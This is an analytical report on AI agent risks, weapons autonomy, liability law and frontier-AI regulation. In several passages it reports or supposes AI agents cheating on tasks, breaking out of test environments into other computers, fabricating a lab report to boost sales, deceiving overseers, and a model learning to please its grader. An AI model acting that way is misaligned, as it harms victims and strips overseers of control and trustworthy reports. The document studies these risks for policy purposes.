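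Some of the evidence supports this reply. In Vaid's teams, removing one sentence greatly reduced the cheating that arose without an example. Warnings also reduced cheating. When nobody objected, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number was 12 after an honest agent posted a warning and two after a second warning. The AI reviewer did not stop agents from trying to cheat, but it kept nearly all of their cheats from being accepted, which may be enough for an operator who cares mainly about the finished work.

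Limits can fail, however, as they did in Anthropic's tests because of a configuration error. This is a familiar engineering problem, and developers can respond with inspections and several layers of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes isolated environments for research, close monitoring of the models its staff use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release.

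A harder problem is that restricting what an agent can do also makes it less useful. If the shopkeeper's agent had no password, it could not misuse one, but it also could not place an order with a supplier. Requiring a person to approve every consequential step would restore human judgement. But if each of the ten million runs in the illustrative sum had one such step, and each approval took a minute, the approvals would take about 167,000 hours a day. Users could share this work by approving their own agents' steps, though people who have approved a hundred harmless requests may stop reading the next one carefully.

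This reply therefore works for narrow tasks but weakens as operators give agents more freedom. Relying on it also means giving up part of the weapons comparison, because the operator restricts what the system can do instead of checking what its user wants.

### Why the risk of catastrophe is low at present

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes the most detailed case that present models are safe enough. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that the company had raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low".

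METR's October review agreed with the rating but not with all of the reasoning. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

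The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. The review's conclusion is about catastrophes, so it offers little reassurance about smaller harms such as break-ins.

It also gives the sceptics less support than the word "low" suggests. If models are safe mainly because they cannot yet do much damage, they may become more dangerous as they improve, even if their users and aims stay the same. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as last year. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, this time from AI that automates research, but considered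 it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

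## Who answers for harm that no person approved?

A break-in by an AI agent may be far from a catastrophe, but somebody still bears the loss. Courts usually make whoever intended the harm, or caused it through carelessness, pay for it. That is hard when no person approved the harmful step. Courts and governments faced a simpler version of this problem long ago, with weapons that fire without anyone pulling the trigger.

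### Spring guns and landmines

Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that thieves kept breaking into. In 1967 they fixed a shotgun to a bed and wired it to fire at anyone who opened the bedroom door. Marvin Katko, who had come to take old bottles and jars, opened the door and lost part of his leg. Edward Briney testified that he had not intended to injure anyone. A jury nevertheless awarded Katko $30,000, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award in *Katko v. Briney* (1971). It held that owners may not use a device to do what they could not lawfully do in person, so Briney's absence when the gun fired was no defence.

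California's highest court was stricter in *People v. Ceballos* (1974). Ceballos had rigged a pistol to his garage door, and it shot a teenager in the face. He argued that the shooting was justified because he could lawfully have fired the shot himself had he been there. The court rejected that defence in criminal cases, partly because a person who is present may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, while deadly devices are "without mercy or discretion".

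Both courts easily found someone to hold responsible. The man who set the trap did not choose the victim or the moment, but he chose everything else, and the gun could only fire. The courts still focused on the operator, but they judged him on what he did when he set the trap.

A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, lets armies lay anti-personnel mines if they follow rules meant to prevent misuse, such as those on fencing, marking and self-destruction. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 goes further and forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines under any circumstances. The harm from mines depends very little on what the army intended, because even mines laid carefully and for a lawful purpose cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer, and they can stay live after the war ends and the minefield's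 fence and map are gone.

The treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact. A Claymore mine that a soldier sets off by hand is outside the definition, but the same Claymore with a tripwire is banned because no person decides to detonate it.

Five countries that border Russia have since left the treaty: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland. They gave notice in 2025, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no suspension clause and a state at war cannot leave until the war ends. The Baltic and Polish defence ministers cited the growing military threat and promised to keep protecting civilians. That promise relies again on careful use, which the treaty's supporters had considered inadequate.

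Weapons law has already abandoned operator-centred reasoning for anti-personnel mines, at least among the roughly 160 states still in the Mine Ban Treaty. The withdrawals show that some governments will accept the danger to farmers when they fear invasion, but they are not evidence that the danger has fallen.

### What does human control require?

An autonomous weapon is less predictable than a mine because it looks for its target. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) is a draft by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons. It counts a weapon as autonomous even if a person set the target's parameters, as long as the weapon then finds and attacks the target without an operator intervening. Article 36 (2024), a British campaign group, points out that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack.

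Campaigners want "meaningful human control" over these weapons. The draft's wording is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and it lists measures that states should take. Suppose an army sends a drone to search for enemy radars. Under the draft, commanders should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also be able to anticipate the effects and switch the drone off in time. The drone should not be able to change its mission significantly, for example by learning as it flies, without human intervention.

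None of this requires a person to approve each strike. A United Nations transcript records Turkey's view that the references to human judgement and control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) goes further and calls for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. Such a ban would resemble the one on mines. The draft combines the two approaches, since it also forbids the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the laws of war require.

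American policy includes less about control. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) explains that the directive, which does not cover mines, permits both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. According to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon technology programme, certain autonomous weapons need an extra review by senior officials before development and again before fielding.

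The word "appropriate" lets the department decide how much judgement a weapon needs. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase had survived the 2023 revision and had been central to the American position at the UN. A Senate defence bill would bar the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not specify what that judgement would look like. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but the administration had not published one by late September.

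### The UN talks in 2026

Negotiators spent much of 2026 arguing over wording. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the United States rejected the term "human control" at one session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Human Rights Watch had complained in January that the draft no longer required a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to its users. By August the draft again had a similar requirement, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) said helped to put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

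In September the requirement was cut again. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats forced the removal of several safeguards, including human review of AI-selected targets. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Xinhua report based on the same story, adds that the changes came on the last day, in a closed meeting where the two countries had about ten lawyers each and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

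The CCW's review conference in November was supposed to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, but the CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written from a pro-treaty standpoint, describes how the majority gave way overnight. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

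The experts will therefore draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Both reactions are understandable, because the talks now have a drafting task they lacked before, but the same two governments can still veto the result.

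### Can a person approve a strike without judging it?

Most of these proposals assume that human judgement improves any decision a human takes part in. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (April 2026), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic disputes this for language-model agents that combine information from drones, satellites, intercepted messages and patrol reports. The "kill chain" is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

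In one of her examples, a commander tells an agent that a hostage may be on one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent decides which cameras to trust, whether to send another drone and when it has enough evidence. It may find that three cameras picked up a little blue, matching the hostage's clothes. With older software, programmers had to anticipate such a request, but this agent interprets the request itself. It also breaks the goal into smaller ones, and its memory of earlier missions can change how much confidence it requires.

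Davidovic argues that the features that make the agent useful also take the important judgements away from people. Her minimum test is that human judgement must be a key part of the explanation for what happened. She compares a commander who approves a strike based on an agent's selection to a prosecutor who relies on evidence from a police officer. The officer mentions that the suspect owns the right type of gun but leaves out a video that proves his alibi. If the prosecutor charges the innocent man, the explanation lies mainly in what the officer left out, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

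Others might reply that people exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. Davidovic accepts that humans need not decide every step, but thinks that an agent that keeps revising its plan can end up too far from anything its developers or commanders had in mind. Real-time supervision would be a more convincing answer, but people cannot follow so much processing. They would need another AI system to monitor the agent, and they would then be judging that system's reports.

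The comparison is persuasive about information that never reaches a commander, but less so about information the commander reviews. Nobody can review all the footage from a battlefield, yet an officer may have time to watch three clips of one truck before approving a strike on it. That check would catch an AI agent that mistook a school bus for a troop carrier, though not one that failed to report a second truck with the real hostage on board. Commanders have also long relied on human analysts to filter information, but unlike an AI agent, an analyst who hides evidence can be questioned and punished.

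Davidovic does not claim that such agents already run strikes, and says there is no public evidence that Anduril's well-known command system, Lattice, relies on them. But the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic and would rather have militaries test agents better, build in limits that no language model interprets, and stop treating human sign-off as their main safeguard.

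### The responsibility gap

In the prosecutor's case there is at least a police officer to blame. If an agent does the filtering, there may be nobody in the officer's place. Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper about machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Together their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

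1. People are to blame for a harm only if they could foresee it and had enough control over what caused it.
2. A machine that learns or chooses for itself can act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could foresee or control.
3. So neither of them is to blame for what it then does.
4. The machine is not to blame either, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can really punish it.
5. So nobody is to blame.

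Sparrow adds that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commander to control them fully but are not responsible enough to take the blame.

The premise about foresight is the easiest to attack, because not knowing whom a system will harm is different from not knowing that it may harm someone. A commander who launches a weapon that misidentifies one target in fifty cannot foresee which person it will wrongly kill, but is knowingly risking people's lives, and so is the developer who sells it. If the risk was unreasonable, both are to blame for taking it, whoever the weapon killed. Tests that reveal how often agents overstep their instructions strengthen this reply, since a company that has read the results can hardly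 claim to be surprised.

In some cases, perhaps nobody deserves blame, such as when the risk was small, everyone involved had tested for it, and the alternative weapon would have killed more civilians. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in a 2016 paper, treat such deaths much as engineers treat the failure of a well-built bridge, and ask whether those in charge set a tolerable rate of failure. On their view, a death within that rate is a tragedy for which nobody is to blame. War already involves many such deaths, so Sparrow's demand that someone be to blame would rule out more than robots.

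Another reply, proposed by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens in 2015, is that a person of high enough rank could agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon did. That person would then have a strong reason to be careful. But agreeing to take the blame does not make a person blameworthy, and an institution may choose someone it can spare. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

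In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a pedestrian, the first such death. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had a duty to watch the road and had not been watching, but she did not design the software or decide to rely on one person's attention to correct its mistakes.

Large organisations produced similar gaps long before AI. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987 because it left port with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The manslaughter case against its owner collapsed because English law required a senior individual to be personally guilty, and the faults were spread across the company. Parliament passed the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which lets juries convict an organisation for the way its managers ran it. This supports the view that the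 AI gap is not new, but the older gap closed only because lawmakers changed the law.

Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, also finds a double standard. When a self-driving car kills someone, philosophers try to work out who is responsible, but they rarely conclude that nobody should build such cars. He asks why autonomous weapons should be different. One answer is that weapons are built to kill, so a death doesn't necessarily mean that something failed, as it does with a car. After a road accident, compensation and a safer design may be most of what justice requires. But a commander who may have attacked civilians should face a criminal court, even if insurance compensates the victims.

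States disagree about whether the laws of war leave no one responsible for harm that no person approved. ThePrint reports that the chair of the UN talks said some governments want new rules because the existing ones bind states and individuals, not machines. The *Rolling text* says that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomes this but argues that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful control. That is right about blame but less so about compensation, since a state can pay victims whether or not any of its soldiers did wrong.

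### Who pays for a fraud that nobody ordered?

Civil law makes the same separation, because a court can order someone to pay without finding that they deserve blame. Suppose a company sells air purifiers and tells an AI agent to increase sales by lawful means. The agent writes a fake laboratory report in which the purifiers remove nearly all mould, and emails it to customers. A thousand of them each pay $200 more than the purifier is worth, losing $200,000 in total. No employee sees the report, and the developer that trained the model knows nothing of the sales.

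A fraud claim normally requires somebody who knew that a statement was false or did not care whether it was true, and here nobody fits that description. The customers can still rely on simpler rules, because a seller usually has to honour factual promises about its goods whatever it knew. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a website chatbot had misinformed a grieving passenger about discounted fares. The airline suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

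Those rules may be enough for a customer with a contract. They help less when the victim never dealt with the company, or when the law reserves heavier damages for deliberate wrongs. Lawyers have therefore looked for older legal models that might fit AI agents.

| Model | Who pays for the purifier fraud? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Defective product | Probably nobody | Covers injuries and damaged property better than lost money |
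| Dangerous animal | The company, if it knew of the agent's habit | The first fraud may go uncompensated |
| Employee | The company | The employee must have done wrong, and fraud requires knowledge |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Nobody | Selling purifiers is not like using explosives |
| Risky agent without intentions | The company, and the developer too if it was careless | Courts must decide what careful conduct by a machine would be |

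Product liability is attractive because it can hold the developer liable, and the developer can correct the model. The European Union's new product liability law, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly counts software and AI as products. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so it would not help the purifier customers. They could use it if the agent had instead recommended a setting that started a fire, but they would still have to show that the agent was defective, and the developer might blame the company's instructions.

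The law on animals treats tigers and dogs differently. A tiger's keeper is liable for the injuries it causes, however careful the keeper was. Under the traditional rule, a dog's owner is liable without proof of carelessness only if the owner knew that the dog was dangerous. A sales agent is more like a dog, since many businesses use one without trouble. Under the same rule, the company would be liable if it knew that the agent invented evidence, perhaps because the developer had published tests that showed it. This gives companies a reason not to read the tests, unless courts also ask what they should have known. The rule also developed to deal with bites, so a court would have to extend it to cover lost money.

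Comparing the agent to an employee gives the most natural result. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer forbade them. A salesman who forged a laboratory report to win orders would make his company liable, and the company should not escape liability by replacing him with software. But the employer is liable only if the employee committed a wrong. The salesman committed fraud because he knew the report was false, and it is unclear whether an AI agent knows anything in the sense the law requires.

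Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin try to remove this obstacle in their 2024 essay *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They argue that current AI programs lack intentions as people have them, so a law that requires intent could let those who use AI avoid liability. They propose that courts apply objective standards instead. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonably foreseeable results of its actions, or ask whether the people who designed and used it took reasonable care. They also argue that using an AI agent in place of a human one should not lower the standard of care a person owes.

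Under this approach the purifier company pays, because a human seller who sent out an invented report would have committed fraud. The developer may also have to pay if it failed to take reasonable precautions against such behaviour. The court has to distinguish a lie from a mistake, because an agent that misread a genuine report could have sent customers the same false figure. It can do so without deciding whether the agent has a mind. Whether the agent lied hardly affects compensation, but it should affect punitive damages, which courts impose to punish deliberate or reckless wrongs.

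People who carry out abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, have to pay for the harm they cause even if they were not at fault. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it carries a high risk of physical harm even when everyone takes care, and if few people engage in it. Using an AI sales agent meets neither condition. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that courts should nevertheless treat the training and use of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. His proposal makes more sense for a model that escapes during training and disables a hospital's computers than for a sales agent, because the developer alone chose to run that risk.

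All of these models depend on the defendant having money. Let *f* be the yearly chance of the fraud, *L* the loss and *A* what the company owns. The company's expected cost is then

*f* × min(*L*, *A*).

If there is a 1% chance each year of a $200,000 loss, the expected harm to customers is $2,000 a year. A company with only $10,000 in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected cost is $100. If checking outgoing emails would prevent the fraud and cost $500, the check is worth buying, but this company has no financial reason to buy it. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers charged careless companies more. Making the developer pay what the company cannot would also help, but a liability shield like the one for gun makers would prevent that.

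## How does the comparison chosen shape the rules proposed?

Liability mostly takes effect after something has gone wrong, but governments can also set rules in advance. Those rules depend partly on what officials compare AI to. An official who compares it to a gun will ask who may have it, while one who compares it to a car will ask whether the manufacturer tested it for safety.

### Four views of AI

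| View of AI | Main source of danger | Rules it favours | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tool | A user's purpose | Punish harmful uses | Prosecuting people who use AI for fraud |
| Weapon | The wrong people getting it | License or restrict access | Export controls on chips |
| Hazardous product | Poor design or testing | Duties on developers | Safety tests and incident reports |
| Actor | The system's own conduct | Rules on that conduct | Agents that must refuse illegal orders |

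The tool view, which Howard defended, requires few new laws because fraud is a crime whatever tool the fraudster uses. The weapon view supports earlier action because prosecuting someone after an epidemic cannot undo the harm. Gupta and Reddie define AI weaponization as either the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm or gain an advantage in conflict, or an "objective immediate capability" to do so. Under the second part of this definition, a system that can design new pathogens counts as weaponized regardless of its developer's intentions. Their version of the weapon view therefore drops the assumption that harm depends on a person's intention.

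*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that lawmakers have fallen into an "analogy trap", in which they fit AI into a familiar category because it comes with ready-made rules. Treating AI as a social media platform leads to rules on content and personal data, while treating it as critical infrastructure leads to testing and certification before use. The paper argues that this has produced an incoherent patchwork of rules.

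A patchwork of rules can still make sense. Criminal law, driving licences and manufacturing standards all apply to cars, because drivers and brakes fail in different ways. A danger that none of the rules covers would be a more serious problem.

### What was a "dual-use foundation model"?

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) applied the term "dual use" to general-purpose AI. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and many applications, that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Models that could easily be modified to perform this well also qualified. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

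Knowledge of biology or hacking is dual-use, but evading human control is a different kind of danger. "Permitting" such evasion might refer to a person using a model to hide something from the authorities, which would be ordinary misuse. But it also covers a model that deceives the people in charge of it, which is dangerous even if they all have good intentions.

The definition applied even if the developer had added safeguards against misuse, so it concerned the model's underlying abilities. The order required developers to report their training and safety tests to the government. But Gupta and Reddie point out that it identified the models by size and computing power, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in training. A smaller model that was good at deceiving its overseers could have escaped the reporting duty.

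Paul Scharre, writing for CNAS in 2023, called all three risks somewhat speculative, although he saw early signs of the relevant abilities in models of the time. The risks are less speculative now that models have broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. In June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine "covered frontier models" for 30 days before they give other trusted partners access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the review is voluntary and that officials use classified tests of cyber abilities to select models. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

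The Congressional Research Service compares this treatment of AI to the Wassenaar controls on sensors and lasers. It also sees a shift in federal policy from safety, such as aligning AI with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. The new order thus keeps a part of the 2023 definition that fits dual-use reasoning but drops evasion of human control as a test. Trump still addressed control in a memorandum he signed three days later, which directs national security agencies to adopt only systems that are "steerable, and controllable". This protects the government as a customer but not people harmed by systems the government never bought.

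The administration has also acted on other views of AI. The June order makes prosecuting AI-assisted cybercrime a priority, which fits the view of AI as a tool. The administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, much as a government might stop sales of a weapon.

### California's vetoed bill and its successor

California's legislature paid more attention to what models might do by themselves. Its 2024 bill SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. According to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, the bill's "critical harms" included mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a model acting with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Such harm counted only if the same conduct by a human would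 be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

This wording avoids the question of whether a model can intend anything. A court would imagine a person doing what the model did, much as Ayres and Balkin suggest for civil cases. But some crimes depend on what the offender had in mind, so the court would still have to decide what the imaginary person was thinking.

The bill put most of its duties on developers, starting before training. A developer had to be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model it controlled. It also had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm and to make sure that investigators could trace actions back to the model that took them. A California Assembly committee analysis called an amended version a strong framework for oversight in the face of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems".

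Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) attributes the veto to concerns that the bill could stifle innovation. In his veto message, Newsom also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He added that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

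His point about size is good, and Gupta and Reddie also make it. His point about settings resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety depends on context, but it is much weaker for a model that breaks into a company's computers during training, because nobody has yet chosen a setting for that model.

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that the law still covers a model's own conduct. To count as catastrophic under the law, a risk must involve a possible incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident could involve a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", or one that acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that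 would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

The change from "limited" to "no meaningful" oversight could matter in court. Suppose an employee approves an agent's steps by clicking a button without reading them. That oversight is clearly limited, but the company could argue that it is meaningful because the employee has the power to stop the agent. The newer wording gives companies a reason to keep a person nominally in charge. That person may then become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

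SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in models they use internally. But the law does not set a level of risk at which a developer has to stop.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but few incidents qualify. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests would probably not have qualified. The fraud by the air purifier company's agent would be theft by false pretence if a person committed it, but the losses would have to be more than 5,000 times larger to qualify.

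### New York and the European Union

New York's first proposal was closer to the bill Newsom had vetoed. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) gives this early version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its definition of critical harm included crimes by a model that "acts with no meaningful human intervention". It also required developers to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Some of the 2026 break-ins might have met that reporting test.

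This version also treated human misuse differently from a model's own conduct. If a person used the model to do harm, the developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable result, and better design or safeguards could have prevented it. These conditions did not apply when the model acted without a person.

Legislators replaced this version about three months after it became law. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026) reports that the replacement was signed on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's text adopts California's definitions almost word for word, including the phrase about human oversight. It drops the ban on risky deployment and cuts the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, which is stricter than California's law. Morrison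 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that revenue has replaced computing power in determining which developers count as large. Enforcement starts in January 2027.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes much of its structure from product safety law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble mentions both deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. The code lists loss of control as a risk to assess, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

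Under the Act's timetable, these duties applied from August 2025 and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover a model that only its developer uses. SB 53, by contrast, expressly covers internal use.

### Could Washington override the states?

At the end of November 2026, no federal statute overrode state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes three attempts by the executive branch to override them. In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a statement that federal rules can displace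 laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel state law. Colorado replaced its Act with a weaker one before any court ruled on the lawsuits against the original.

Congress has the power to override state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate those who deploy or use AI and enforce laws that apply to everyone.

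This division would leave states with most of the rules that suit a tool, while Congress took over those that suit a hazardous product. Federal preemption would affect SB 53 and the RAISE Act most, because they consist mainly of transparency and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan proposed keeping state laws that are more protective than the federal law, which would make the federal law a minimum. Broadband Breakfast notes that a Democratic-majority House will take up the question in January.

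### Rules for the system itself

All of these laws describe what a model might do, but they put every duty on a company. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that the law also place duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights. They argue that developers should design agents to obey a broad set of laws, especially in government and other high-stakes settings, and to refuse illegal orders from the people they serve. Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate each law into code, but current models can read and interpret legal texts.

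A law-following agent would not have logged in to the competitor's database for the shopkeeper or invented the purifier company's laboratory report. The rule would apply even if the user had no bad intentions and did not know about the plan. The proposal is less helpful when the law is unclear or permits something harmful. For instance, an agent that accepted the official reading of the law would have helped the NSA collect Americans' phone records. The proposal also assumes that developers can reliably train an agent to obey the law, which is the problem that misalignment poses.

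Alan Chan and colleagues made a more modest proposal in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each running copy of an AI system could carry an identifier linked to information such as who operates it and whether it has passed safety checks. The owner of the competitor's database could then find out whom to contact about the break-in. An identifier works like a number plate, which helps to trace careless drivers but not thieves who remove it. Websites and banks could refuse to deal with agents that lack an identifier, but this would not stop an agent that gets in through a security flaw.

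Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want institutions to treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. They count something as an actor when others have to plan around what it does, respond to its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass it. For example, when a fraud-detection system flags a payment, the bank freezes the customer's account. They do not claim that these systems are conscious or should have legal personhood. They propose checks and balances among the four kinds of actor, modelled on constitutional government.

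The definition captures influence better than independence. A navigation app qualifies because millions of drivers follow its directions, even if it does only what its developer intended. A research model that escapes during training might not qualify, because nobody outside the laboratory has had to plan around it yet. The definition is therefore more useful for studying the power of widely used systems than for deciding which systems need containment.

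Critics also worry that calling AI an actor would let companies avoid responsibility for what it does, a defence Air Canada tried with its chatbot. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues reply that states and corporations also count as actors although neither has a mind, and that treating them as actors helps others hold them accountable. But corporate law also shields shareholders from most of a company's debts, and an AI agent, unlike a corporation, usually has no assets that a court can seize.

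The first version of the RAISE Act answers this worry better, because it held the developer responsible even if a model acted without a person. However, the current version keeps a clause from the first that lets a developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. A developer might try to describe its own model as such a factor, though the clause does not oblige a court to agree. Lawmakers could prevent the argument by stating that a model's conduct never reduces the responsibility of the company that built or deployed it.

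### Limits on capability and promises of control

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

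Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability a model gave to the token that actually came next at position *i* in a text of *n* tokens, then

perplexity = exp[−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ].

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower scores. Perplexity is attractive for a reason similar to uranium enrichment, since inspectors could use a single number to determine whether a developer had crossed a regulatory threshold.

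Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. This objection is serious because Højmark and colleagues found that o3 became more inclined to please its grader during such training, so a badly chosen limit could make models less trustworthy.

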